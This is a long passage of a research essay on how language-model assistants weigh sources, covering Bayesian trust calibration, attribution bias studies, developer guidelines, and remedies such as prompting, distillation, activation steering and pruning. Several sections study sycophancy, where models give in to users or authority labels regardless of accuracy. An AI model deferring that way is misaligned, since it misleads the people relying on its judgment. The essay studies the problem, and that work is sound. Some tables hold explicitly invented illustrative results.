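The questions could have two options and concern invented facts, such as which of two villages has the older well. The researcher would tell the model that a source had answered either 90% or 50% of several thousand similar questions correctly, describe the source as either kind or cruel but equally truthful, and then give the source's answer. The researcher would measure how much this information raised the model's log-odds for that answer.

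The correct shift is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for the accurate source and 0 for the one that guesses. A source's moral character should not affect either shift. The last two columns show invented results that would confirm the hypothesis.

| Source | Correct shift | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, kind | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 90% accurate, cruel | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
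| 50% accurate, kind | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% accurate, cruel | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

In this example, training reduces the difference between accurate and inaccurate sources from 1.2 to 0.8, when it should be 2.2. It increases the difference between kind and cruel sources from 0.1 to 1.0, when it should be 0. Because post-training can increase all of a model's log-odds, the researcher should also report the effect of character as a fraction of the effect of accuracy.

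A source's character is irrelevant to its credibility only if its track record is long and covers the same kind of question. Suppose a listener expects kind sources to be right 80% of the time and cruel ones 70%, and weighs that expectation as heavily as ten past answers. If a kind source and a cruel source each get 18 out of 20 answers right, the listener should estimate their accuracy at 87% and 83% respectively, a difference of 0.26 in log-odds. If each gets 900 out of 1,000 right, the justified difference is only 0.01.

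The experiment would need several controls:

- The cruel source's bad acts should involve no deceit, and a separate source should be polite but dishonest. Without an accuracy record, a model should discount the dishonest source much more than the cruel one. With a long record, it should discount neither, unless the dishonest source has a new reason to lie.
- Another source should have an unpleasant trait that isn't a moral failing, such as a grating voice. A model that discounts this source as much as the cruel one is reacting to unpleasantness in general.
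- Some claims should be harmless and others harmful. If the model discounts cruel sources only when their claims are harmful, the cause may be the combination of speaker and subject, as when a cruel person asks about poisons.
- Each checkpoint should start with about the same lead on the questions it answers. Invented facts help, because every checkpoint should begin near 50%.

The wording of each claim should also stay the same for every source. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, did this with 1,075 political posts, which a model judged while playing various citizens. Each post appeared once without an author and once under each of three Spanish party leaders' names. Adding a name lowered average support by 0.10 to 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the content of the posts can't explain the differences between names. But real politicians differ in many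 ways at once, so invented people are better for testing a single trait.

Testing the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 would show when in training any discount appears. The researcher should use plain text as well as the chat format, because many base models handle the chat format badly. To find out whether safety data cause the discount, the researcher could train models with and without those data, using the code that Zahraei and colleagues have released.

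Running the test with and without reasoning would also be useful. Reasoning removed most of the conflation that Cho and colleagues found, but it made some large models misreport documents more often. In Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning widened the faithfulness gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

If a model gives cruel sources less weight, comparing accurate sources with ones that guess would help explain why. Cruelty should reduce the accurate source's influence but make little difference to the guesser's if it leads the model to treat a source's answers as less informative. If training has instead taught the model to avoid agreeing with bad people, both sources should lose about the same amount of influence. The model would then rate an answer as less likely when a cruel guesser gives it than when the prompt merely mentions it.

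## What would well-calibrated source sensitivity require of an assistant?

An assistant that weighs sources well changes its answer exactly as much as a source's accuracy justifies. This standard implies six requirements, each of which researchers can test by changing one feature of a prompt.

| Requirement | Change to the prompt | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief follows the strength of the evidence | State a different accuracy for the source | Log-odds move by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio |
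| A source at chance has no influence | Replace a bare mention of an answer with a guesser's claim | No change |
| Trust stays within the source's subject | Ask the pharmacologist about bridges instead of drugs | The pharmacologist counts for about as much as any layperson |
| Copies count once | Repeat a report, or add someone who only passes it on | No change, whereas an independent report adds its full weight |
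| Character counts only through honesty or accuracy | Add a conviction for assault, then one for fraud | Assault changes almost nothing, while fraud lowers the weight unless a long record already reflects it |
| The source matters less once the model can check the argument | Add a proof that the model can follow | A professor's proof and a stranger's get nearly the same probability |

The last requirement is the hardest to test, because a model can make mistakes when it checks an argument. Suppose a model has read a proof and is 98% sure that it is valid. A mathematician who endorses 90% of valid proofs and 10% of flawed ones then endorses this one. If the mathematician's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model's confidence should rise to about 99.8%. If the model couldn't follow the proof and started at 50%, the same endorsement should raise its confidence to 90%. Both are increases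 of 2.2 in log-odds, so here researchers should compare changes in probability instead. They should also include flawed proofs, because without them a model that accepts every tidy-looking proof would pass.

Passing one of these tests says little about the others. GPT-6 Sol, for example, made full use of sources' records but mishandled repeated reports.

### A score with two numbers

The first two requirements lend themselves to a simple score. For each source, a researcher calculates the shift in log-odds that Bayes' rule requires, measures the model's actual shift, and fits a straight line:

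observed shift = intercept + slope × correct shift

The slope measures how well the model distinguishes good sources from bad ones, and the intercept measures how far it moves toward an answer when the source is worthless. An ideal model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

In an invented test, three models answer four-option questions. Each model gives its own answer a 55% chance and the other options 15% each, and its own answer is right 55% of the time. Each question comes with a claim from one of two sources, used equally often. One source is right 90% of the time, so its claim should add 3.3 to the log-odds of the answer it names. The other guesses, so its claim should add nothing.

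The first model adds 3 regardless of who makes the claim, the second adds nothing, and the third follows Bayes' rule. Each model's lead is 1.3, so a shift larger than that changes its answer.

| Model | Slope | Intercept | Flip rate when both sources are always wrong | Accuracy when the sources are right as often as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everyone | 0 | 3 | 100% | 57.5% |
| Follows no one | 0 | 0 | 0% | 55% |
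| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 0 | 50% | 72.5% |

The model that follows no one is the least accurate of the three, because it ignores a source that is right nine times out of ten. The Bayesian model is wrong whenever that source is, but it makes far fewer errors than it would by ignoring the source. Flip rate alone would still rate the model that follows no one as perfect and the Bayesian one as mediocre. A developer who trained only to reduce the flip rate would therefore be training the model to ignore even reliable sources.

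Models can score badly on both slope and intercept. Fitting this line to the shifts that Guo and colleagues measured for stated accuracies from 1% to 99% gives a slope of about 0.2 and an intercept of 3.0 for Qwen 3.5, and 0.04 and 1.7 for Gemma 4. A researcher should first subtract the effect of a bare mention. The test also needs sources with accuracies above and below chance, since a high intercept can compensate for a low slope at any one accuracy. The line describes an average, so the researcher should also report how widely individual questions scatter around it.

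The score depends on knowing the correct shift, which is hard to determine for real sources. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid this problem by checking a model against its own estimates. They ask it how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach after learning the evidence, and they compare this with the probability it states. The method works even for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether an action is immoral.

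Atwell and colleagues also separate evidence from flattery by comparing prompts in which nobody gives an opinion, an unnamed third party predicts the outcome, or the user does. If a model shifts its estimate more for the user than for the third party, they count the extra shift as sycophancy. They found this in several models, and it usually increased the error of models that already shifted too far. In a model that shifts too little, sycophancy could bring the estimate closer to the right figure by accident.

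However, a model can be consistent and still be wrong about how reliable its sources are. A model that assumed people from one country always lie, and updated accordingly, would pass a consistency test. So tests that use sources with stated accuracies or known records are still necessary.

### Is ignoring the source a neutral policy?

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues against the simpler proposal that an assistant should ignore who is speaking and judge only what they say. But its experiments show how badly models can use information about a source.

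Between December 2025 and January 2026, Loi ran 26 automated conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated the strength of a short policy argument from 0 to 1. In most of them, the model saw the argument without an author and then saw the same text under six different attributions. One argument held that governments should worry mainly about hostile uses of AI. Sonnet 4 gave it 0.65 without an author, 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers. In each of eight other conversations, the model gave the same rating all seven times.

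Sonnet 4's explanations also conflicted, with an unexpected opinion counting against one politician and in favour of another. When an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing was attributed to a leader of the centre-left SPD, Sonnet 4 lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.60 because the position didn't fit her party. When an argument for loosening the limit was attributed to a fiscally conservative former finance minister, it raised the score from 0.65 to 0.75 because his change of mind suggested the case was strong.

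The model saw the names one after another, so its earlier ratings may have influenced the later ones. Loi therefore ran a preregistered follow-up in which each rating came from a separate request. It produced 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments about American AI policy:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
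|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

If Sol simply marked down anything attributed to CODEPINK, both arguments should have received lower ratings under its name. Loi's explanation is that the model treated the security argument as unlikely to come from an anti-war group and rated it lower for that reason. The experiment can't exclude other explanations, since the two groups also differ in expertise and in how familiar the model is with them. It also didn't test the arguments without a name, so we don't know whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the Republicans' name raised it. GPT-4o and the evaluator showed only small effects of this kind.

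If Loi's explanation is right, the model made a mistake by the Bayesian standard. Someone who doubts that CODEPINK wrote a text should treat it roughly as anonymous, and anonymity doesn't make an argument weaker. But a false attribution might suggest that somebody is trying to deceive the reader, which would be a reason to check the premises. If CODEPINK did write the text, the group was arguing against its usual position, which would normally make it more credible.

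Loi nevertheless thinks that ignoring sources is a substantive policy that needs a defence like any other. It is the right policy for a proof, because readers can check the proof without knowing who wrote it. But most of what assistants read is testimony, and ignoring its source discards evidence about whether the speaker was in a position to know and what they stood to lose by speaking.

He describes two ways of writing rules for a model's reasoning. The "Platonic" way sets a single standard of correct reasoning and excludes the source by default. The "Liberal" way, which he prefers, sets procedures that people committed to a shared inquiry could not reasonably reject. Under it, a model would separately assess the quality of the reasoning, the source's credibility on that subject, and the likelihood that the source really made the argument. It would check the logic without regard to the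 source's name, use the name only to assess premises it has to take on trust, and show the user where it had done each.

### The case for hiding the source

One argument for blind evaluation is fairness. Two people who submit the same essay should get the same mark, and examiners and journals often hide names for this reason. In Germani and Spitale's tests, an author's nationality could change a model's rating of the same statement. Leaving nationality out would protect authors more reliably than any instruction to use it sensibly.

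Hiding the name also does little harm when the reader can see everything relevant. Satla and Nagaraj found that models rated answers labelled as their own about 0.06 points higher on a seven-point scale than anonymous answers, and answers labelled as another model's about 0.05 points lower. These differences are tiny, but keeping them does nothing for an evaluator.

The other argument is that anyone can forge a label. Kumar and Chopra found that "According to the verified source" was the most persuasive of the wordings they tried on open models, but a liar can type it as easily as "One source suggests".

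Forgery can quickly make a source's name useless as evidence. Suppose genuine pages from a medicines regulator are right 95% of the time on yes/no questions, which gives their claims a likelihood ratio of 19. Impostors then start publishing pages under the regulator's name, all of them promoting false claims. If 10% of the pages carrying the name are forged, the ratio falls to 5.9. At 30% it is 2.0, and at 50% it is 0.9, so the name no longer supports the claim. An assistant that can't estimate the share of forged pages may be safer ignoring the name.

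Loi's opponents can also accept his account of testimony and still argue that we should judge a policy by how models carry it out. When models revised their answers after hearing from real news outlets, the change was almost unrelated to the outlets' reliability. A model that uses source names this badly loses the fairness of blind evaluation and gains very little accuracy. Loi's approach is also hard to audit. He accepts that two systems could follow the same norms and reach different judgments, and he leaves auditable standards to later work. Until those exist, a developer could defend almost any biased rating as a contextual judgment.

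Those who want models to use sources can argue that hiding sources helps liars. A fraudulent laboratory can invent cleaner data than the messy results an honest one reports, and an assistant that sees only the text will prefer the invented data. The risk of forgery is a reason to check where a page came from, for example by its web address or a digital signature, and to give an unverified name little weight, as Bayes' rule implies anyway. Models are also improving, and a developer who hides all sources because older models misused them would lose the benefit.

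Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify the assistant's task. If it is marking an essay or comparing two pieces of code, the work itself contains everything it needs, and the author's name should be hidden. If it is deciding whether a drug interacts with grapefruit, it needs to know who is making the claim. Many policy arguments require judging both the reasoning and the source, which a developer could handle in two steps. The model would first rate the reasoning without seeing the author's name, then see the name and revise only its confidence in the premises it can't check. Hiding the name is more reliable than asking the model to disregard it, because the name can still affect the model's score even when its explanation follows the instruction.

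This also answers part of Loi's objection to fixed standards. He argues that nobody can list in advance what every speaker would lose by each departure from an expected position, and he is probably right. But the six requirements don't depend on such a list. Bayes' rule specifies how a model should use its estimate of a source's accuracy, while the estimate comes from evidence and judgment.

### What the developers ask for

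OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules relevant to source sensitivity, though most of them concern which instructions a model should obey. OpenAI moved further toward questions of evidence during 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. OpenAI's text from a year earlier mentioned a model misled by a malicious website only as an example under the heading of misaligned goals.

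The October revision also has a new section on context, which covers memories, files and the output of tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes its main rules. A model should weigh how useful a piece of context is against the risk that it is outdated or misunderstood, and should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. In one example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed. That one unusual feature is enough to justify verifying a source the agent normally trusts.

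Under the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should similarly treat instructions it finds in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. Claude should also trust a channel of information only as far as its security warrants, which depends partly on who else can write to it. This matters for factual claims too, because someone who can alter a file can insert false facts as well as commands.

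OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish disputes about values from questions that evidence can settle. OpenAI has asked its models to describe the significant views fairly, with particular attention to those supported by reliable evidence. Anthropic wants Claude to be balanced where a question is genuinely contested and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. In Bayesian terms, such a body's statement is strong evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it.

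The two documents differ more in method than in aim. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. A rule about changed bank details is easy to test, but a general disposition to judge sources well may cover cases nobody foresaw.

None of these rules specifies how much weight a model should give a particular source. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new ones have overdetermined answers and so give no guidance in difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details is open to the same criticism, since almost everyone would want the agent to ask. A harder example would be a regulator's three-year-old page that contradicts a large, recent trial funded by a manufacturer.

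Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI found that its later GPT-5 models complied with the Model Spec at mid-to-high 80s percent rates. Those rates cover all kinds of behaviour, with no separate score for weighing sources.

### Who decides which sources are reliable?

Someone has to supply the estimates of accuracy, and whoever does gains influence over what a very large number of users believe. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A list of approved sources would raise a similar worry about facts.

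We can sometimes check reliability, unlike morality. If a developer's ratings imply that an outlet is right 90% of the time, about 90% of a random sample of its claims should be true. Outsiders could run this check on a published list of ratings and compare outlets with different politics to look for systematic errors.

The check works worst on claims that divide people, where it is most wanted, because those claims often stay unresolved for years. Football scores and election results are easy to verify, but an outlet can report them accurately and still be careless about divisive claims. Choosing which claims to sample and who judges them can also bring back the original dispute. A single rating for each outlet would also break the requirement to keep trust within a subject.

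Loi would instead make the reasons open to challenge rather than settle the list. He wants a model to base its picture of a source on the source's track record, institutional commitments and public positions. A user who thinks a rating is wrong could then point to the record. Otherwise, stereotypes in the training text could lead the model to discount groups who are already given too little credit, the injustice Fricker describes.

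Users can reasonably make some of these choices themselves. If someone asks for a summary based only on two newspapers they like, the assistant should write one. But if the user then asks whether a story is true, the assistant should use everything it knows, including what other sources have reported.

### Believing a claim and speaking about a person

How much a model should rely on someone's word is separate from what it should say about them. An assistant can accept the grapefruit claim from the pharmacologist with the assault conviction without approving of the assault, and in most conversations it has no reason to mention the conviction.

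The difference also matters when the model has good reason to discount what someone says. Suppose a source has an expertise of 0.9 and the model puts their honesty at 0.7. By the simple formula for yes/no claims, their report should add only 0.66 to the log-odds, compared with 1.52 if their honesty were 0.9. The model should therefore give the report less than half the weight, even though the person is still much more likely to be honest than not. Calling them a liar would be unjustified and could do them serious harm if the estimate were wrong. The model can warn the user without accusing the source by saying something like "I couldn't find independent confirmation of this."

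Tact can conflict with openness. In its section on context, OpenAI says a model should not use or mention information merely because it is available, as KIberblick reports, and one of its examples is a draft to colleagues that must not reveal a user's pregnancy. Loi wants people to be able to examine a model's judgments about sources, since nobody can correct a discount they can't see. A model can usually meet both demands by leaving out personal facts that have no bearing on the claim, giving the reasons that do, and answering truthfully if the user asks how it weighed a source. OpenAI already requires full and accurate answers to questions about how a model used context. Meeting both demands is harder when the relevant fact is itself private, such as an illness that affects a witness's memory.

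This distinction requires researchers to measure a model's probabilities separately from its wording. Raters in preference training usually see only the wording. They could reward a model for speaking coldly about disreputable people even if its estimates of their claims stayed the same, or for speaking politely about everyone even if it gave some people's claims less weight. A test that scored only tone would wrongly find a moral bias in the first model and miss the bias in the second.

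## Can prompting or further training improve how assistants weigh sources?

Researchers can make a model follow bad sources less often by changing its prompt, its training or its internal workings. It is harder to do this without also making the model ignore good sources. A few interventions help models distinguish between sources, but several of the most effective mainly make models less responsive to all sources.

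### Rating the source before answering

The simplest remedy is to make the model assess the source first. Ashkinaze and colleagues, in tests with news outlets, had models rate an outlet's reliability from 0 to 1, explain how the rating affected their answer, and then give a final number. The prompt also told the models to change their answers a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones.

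This roughly tripled the correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the change, though the correlation stayed below 0.1. The gain is small, but it reflects better discrimination between more and less reliable outlets, because shrinking every change by the same proportion would not have altered the correlation.

A second prompt described the task as Bayesian updating and gave the same advice about reliable and unreliable sources. It also helped the models distinguish between outlets, but they changed their answers too much and abandoned more of their correct answers. A third prompt instructed the models to decide whether their original answer was correct before considering a change. This helped them keep correct answers, even though the prompt didn't mention reliability.

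The test makes any prompt that increases updating look worse than it might be in practice. About four in five of the outlets' figures were false, and the reliable outlets gave false figures as often as the unreliable ones, so judging outlets better couldn't make the models more accurate. To measure that benefit, researchers would need a test in which reliable outlets are right more often than unreliable ones.

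### Telling the model to ignore the source

Liao and Cao tried the opposite approach with their image-reading model, telling it to weigh only the evidence in an article and ignore which outlet had published it. The gap between reputable and disreputable outlets fell by 89%, from 5.79 to 0.65 in log-odds, while the effect of the article's sourcing quality rose from 3.29 to 8.02.

The model could therefore follow the instruction, but doing so discarded useful information, since its ranking of the outlets had mostly matched professional ratings.

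The instruction also made the model rely more on an article's presentation, which a liar can fake. Both versions of each article stated the same facts, but the well-sourced version cited named sources and public records, while the badly sourced version used anonymous sources and sensational language. A reader who can't check whether those records exist still needs to know who published the article.

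### Less sycophancy, less updating

Prompts that discourage agreement with the user can also make a model less receptive to other sources. Shapira and colleagues tested two such prompts, neither of which mentioned experts, textbooks or tools. One told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct. The other told it to put truth above approval and not to change an answer just because the user pushed back.

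The researchers then measured how often models adopted suggestions from users and from trustworthy sources, again with half the suggestions correct. Both rates fell, and across the prompts the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in four leading commercial models. In two smaller open models, where the researchers also tried changing the activations directly, the correlation was 0.90. A developer who measured only agreement with users would have counted these changes as improvements.

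These correlations show that the drop in following users is linked to the drop in following trustworthy sources, but not how large the second drop is. The correlation would be just as high if the second drop were always a quarter of the first, which might be a worthwhile tradeoff. Some of the second drop could even be desirable, if the models had been giving trustworthy sources too much weight. To judge a particular prompt, a developer needs to know the size of both drops and estimate how much weight each source deserves.

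### Training a model to count copies once

Training can correct a specific mistake while largely preserving a model's preferences between sources. *Whose Facts Win?* first tested a prompt that told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let repetition influence their choice. The prompt weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences.

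They then trained Gemma 3, a model with four billion parameters, to imitate its own answers to prompts without repetition. The method works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model. The "teacher" stays fixed, and training changes the "student".
2. Show the teacher two conflicting tables, each with a named source, and record how probable it considers each answer.
3. Show the student the same conflict with one of the tables repeated.
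4. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The student also practised on conflicts without repetition, so that its ordinary preferences would change as little as possible. The training objective was

0.2 × difference without repetition + 0.8 × difference with repetition

where each difference is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. A final 200 training steps used only the first term.

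The researchers trained the student on newspapers and private individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media accounts, using a prompt that drew attention to credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and an unnamed source, repetition shifted the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points before training and 9.55 points after, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

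When agencies and social media accounts conflicted, the effect of repetition on the model fell by 78.3%, while the model's preference for agencies rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

However, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes about which sources to trust. The tests also don't show whether the trained model would give full weight to a second, independent report, because the prompts don't indicate whether one of two accounts with identical tables was copied from the other. The researchers note that simply deleting duplicates would have worked in their artificial setting. Deleting duplicates is harder when real web pages repeat a claim in different words.

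### Training a model to use a track record

Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily teach a model to judge its sources. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models the answers of two "peers", which stood for other AI models working on the same problem. The models also saw both peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, and reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer.

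The researchers checked what the models had learned by swapping the peers' reliability at test time, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. In another test, both peers were wrong. The table gives the accuracy of one trained model per task.

| Model and task | What the peers provided | Usual test | Reliability swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, mathematics | Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
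| Qwen 2.5, mathematics | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2, coding | Answers only | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2, coding | Answers and reasoning | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the peers made little difference to the models' accuracy, but it should have ruined it if the models had relied on the records. They had therefore mostly learned to choose between the current answers. This can be sensible when the peers show reasoning that the models can check, but it works less well when the peers give only answers.

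A model that follows a peer with a perfect record to a wrong answer isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the swapped test suggests that the record wasn't why these models answered incorrectly when both peers were wrong. They seem to have accepted one of the peers' answers even when neither was correct.

Zhou and colleagues addressed this by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the earlier questions and answers, and writes a short profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. The model can't skip assessing its peers, because it has nothing else to work on in the first stage.

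Even without training, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5% when the peers gave only answers to the coding questions. The improvement fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often recognise which source has the better record but fail to use that knowledge when they choose an answer.

The researchers then added a second reward, which gave the model 1 point for correctly naming the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage and 0 otherwise. With the full method, a Qwen 3 model with four billion parameters outperformed a 30-billion-parameter one that had no access to the peers' history. Leading commercial models came close to 100% accuracy.

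This is good evidence that models can learn to distinguish sources by their records, though the reward trains them to rank sources, not to judge how much to trust each one. A model earns the same point for identifying the better peer whether that peer is right 60% or 100% of the time. When the better peer is always right, as in the tests above, a model can get every answer correct by copying that peer. Training calibrated trust would require peers who are sometimes wrong and a reward that depends on the probability the model assigns.

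Training of this kind also requires someone to know which peer is reliable, which is easy to establish for mathematics problems with an answer key but much harder for news outlets. A model trained to rely on track records becomes vulnerable to a source that builds a good one to exploit later.

### Removing an authority direction

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it is answering, without retraining it. Kumar and Chopra used this to reduce deference to "verified" sources. They ran each trivia question with no source, with a verified source giving the correct answer, and with a verified source giving a wrong answer. They calculated the average change in the model's activations for each kind of endorsement, then combined the two changes into a single "authority direction".

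Activations are long lists of numbers, so a direction can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. If *h* is the model's activation at some point and *v* is an arrow of length 1 along the authority direction, the intervention replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The product *h* · *v* is how far the activation extends along the arrow, and the formula subtracts that amount. Kumar and Chopra first removed any overlap with a direction for the ordinary assistant role, so that the intervention would not work simply by disrupting that role.

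The table shows how often each model gave the verified source's wrong answer before and after the removal. For the second task, which covers everyday physical situations, the researchers reused the direction they had found with trivia.

| Model | Trivia | Everyday physics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
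| OLMo 2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

The method nearly eliminated the problem in Qwen3.5, reduced it in three other models and failed in Gemma 4. The researchers found no loss of accuracy on general knowledge or mathematics, but they tested each model on only 300 general knowledge questions and 200 mathematics questions, so the results don't rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 percentage points.

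Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still benefit when a verified source was right. They may not, because the authority direction averages the effects of correct and incorrect endorsements, so removing it should weaken both. The direction also isn't specific to sources. When the researchers added it in conversations where a user kept repeating a false claim, GPT-OSS gave in 91% of the time instead of 39%.

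Liao and Cao had a similar difficulty with news outlets. They pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with low credibility whenever it read an article from a reputable outlet. This cut the gap between reputable and disreputable outlets by 41%, but it made the model treat reputable outlets in general as less credible and couldn't correct individual mistakes in its ranking.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

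Shapira and colleagues instead changed the model permanently by pruning it, which means setting a few of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero. Pruning can remove a behaviour, but the right weights are hard to find among billions.

They began with 512 examples in which a model had given in to a user, and measured the model's loss on each response. The loss is high when the model considers a response improbable. For each weight *w*, they then estimated how much the loss would rise if the weight became zero:

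change in loss ≈ −*w* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

The slope measures how much the loss changes for a small increase in the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes the weight by −*w*, so the slope times −*w* estimates the resulting change in loss. If this estimate is large and positive, removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely.

They made a similar calculation for 512 examples of ordinary behaviour, such as following instructions and answering neutral questions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those examples. Among the rest, they set to zero the 1,000 weights with the highest sycophancy scores, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

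The table compares pruning with other remedies in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first column of results shows how often the model gave way to a user on new questions, and the others show its accuracy on two tests of general ability.

| Remedy | Gave way to the user | Academic subjects | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 57.0% | 62.4% |
| Prompt to avoid being overly agreeable | 21.8% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
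| Prompt to put truth above approval | 43.2% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Changing activations | 55.0% | 45.0% | 21.6% |
| Pruning 1,000 chosen weights | 37.5% | 57.7% | 61.6% |
| Pruning 1,000 random weights | 57.4% | 57.1% | 63.2% |

The first prompt reduced sycophancy the most but seriously damaged the model's knowledge. Pruning had a smaller effect but barely reduced general ability. In Qwen2.5, however, pruning reduced the sycophancy rate from 51.3% to 29.4%, while neither prompt brought it below 43%.

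But pruning also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. The next table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model toward the suggested answer before and after pruning.

| Model and claim | Made by the user | Made by a reliable source | Reliable source's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, correct claim | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 0.23 → −0.09 |
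| Llama 3.1, wrong claim | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 0.90 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, correct claim | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 | 5.80 → 5.43 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong claim | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 | 8.60 → 6.49 |

The reliable source's advantage over the user shrank in every row and almost disappeared in Llama. In Qwen, the reliable source's influence fell by a slightly smaller percentage than the user's, so discrimination improved a little by that measure.

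Pruning may still have brought some of the shifts closer to the right size. On a four-option question, a source that is 90% accurate should shift the model's answer by about 3.3, and Llama had been shifting by around 6. After pruning, it shifted by 2.86 for a reliable source's correct claim. But it shifted by about as much for a user who offered no evidence, so pruning reduced excessive deference in general without teaching the model which sources to trust.

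### How to tell better judgment from stubbornness

Different interventions can produce the same drop in flip rate. Suppose a model shifts by 4 for a source that is 90% accurate and by 2 for one that guesses. The correct shifts are 3.3 and 0. Three hypothetical interventions change the model's shifts in different ways.

The flip rate in the table is for questions where the model starts with the right answer, with a lead of 1.5, and both sources suggest a wrong one. The last column is for cases where the model starts with a wrong answer, with a lead of 3, and the accurate source tries to correct it.

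| Intervention | Shift for accurate source | Shift for guesser | Slope | Flip rate | Accepts the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 100% | Yes |
| Halves every shift | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 50% | No |
| Subtracts 1.7 from every shift | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% | No |
| Judges sources better | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | Yes |

All three interventions halve the flip rate, so they look the same in a test that uses only wrong suggestions. The slope from the previous section's scoring method differs between them, because only the last intervention makes the model better at distinguishing the two sources. That model is also the only one that still accepts a correction it should accept.

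An adequate evaluation would therefore include correct and incorrect claims from both good and bad sources, with the good sources right more often, and test every combination before and after the intervention. Kumar and Chopra propose a similar test for assistants that use tools. They would keep a tool's claim the same while changing the claim's stated source, separately vary whether the claim is true, and check whether the assistant's later actions change as well.

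By this standard, the evidence of better discrimination is strongest for the rating prompt and the training on track records. The training on repeated tables improved one aspect of discrimination. All three involve comparing sources or kinds of evidence. The pruning and the prompts against sycophancy targeted only cases where a model should have resisted, and the models became more resistant in general.

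Developers could apply the same idea to preference training by building preference pairs about sources, much as Zahraei and colleagues reduced unfaithful summaries by rebuilding the pairs. In some pairs, the better answer would accept a correction from a source with a good record, and in others it would reject the same correction from a source with a bad record. If the better answer always rejected the correction, a model could earn the full reward by ignoring corrections from every source.
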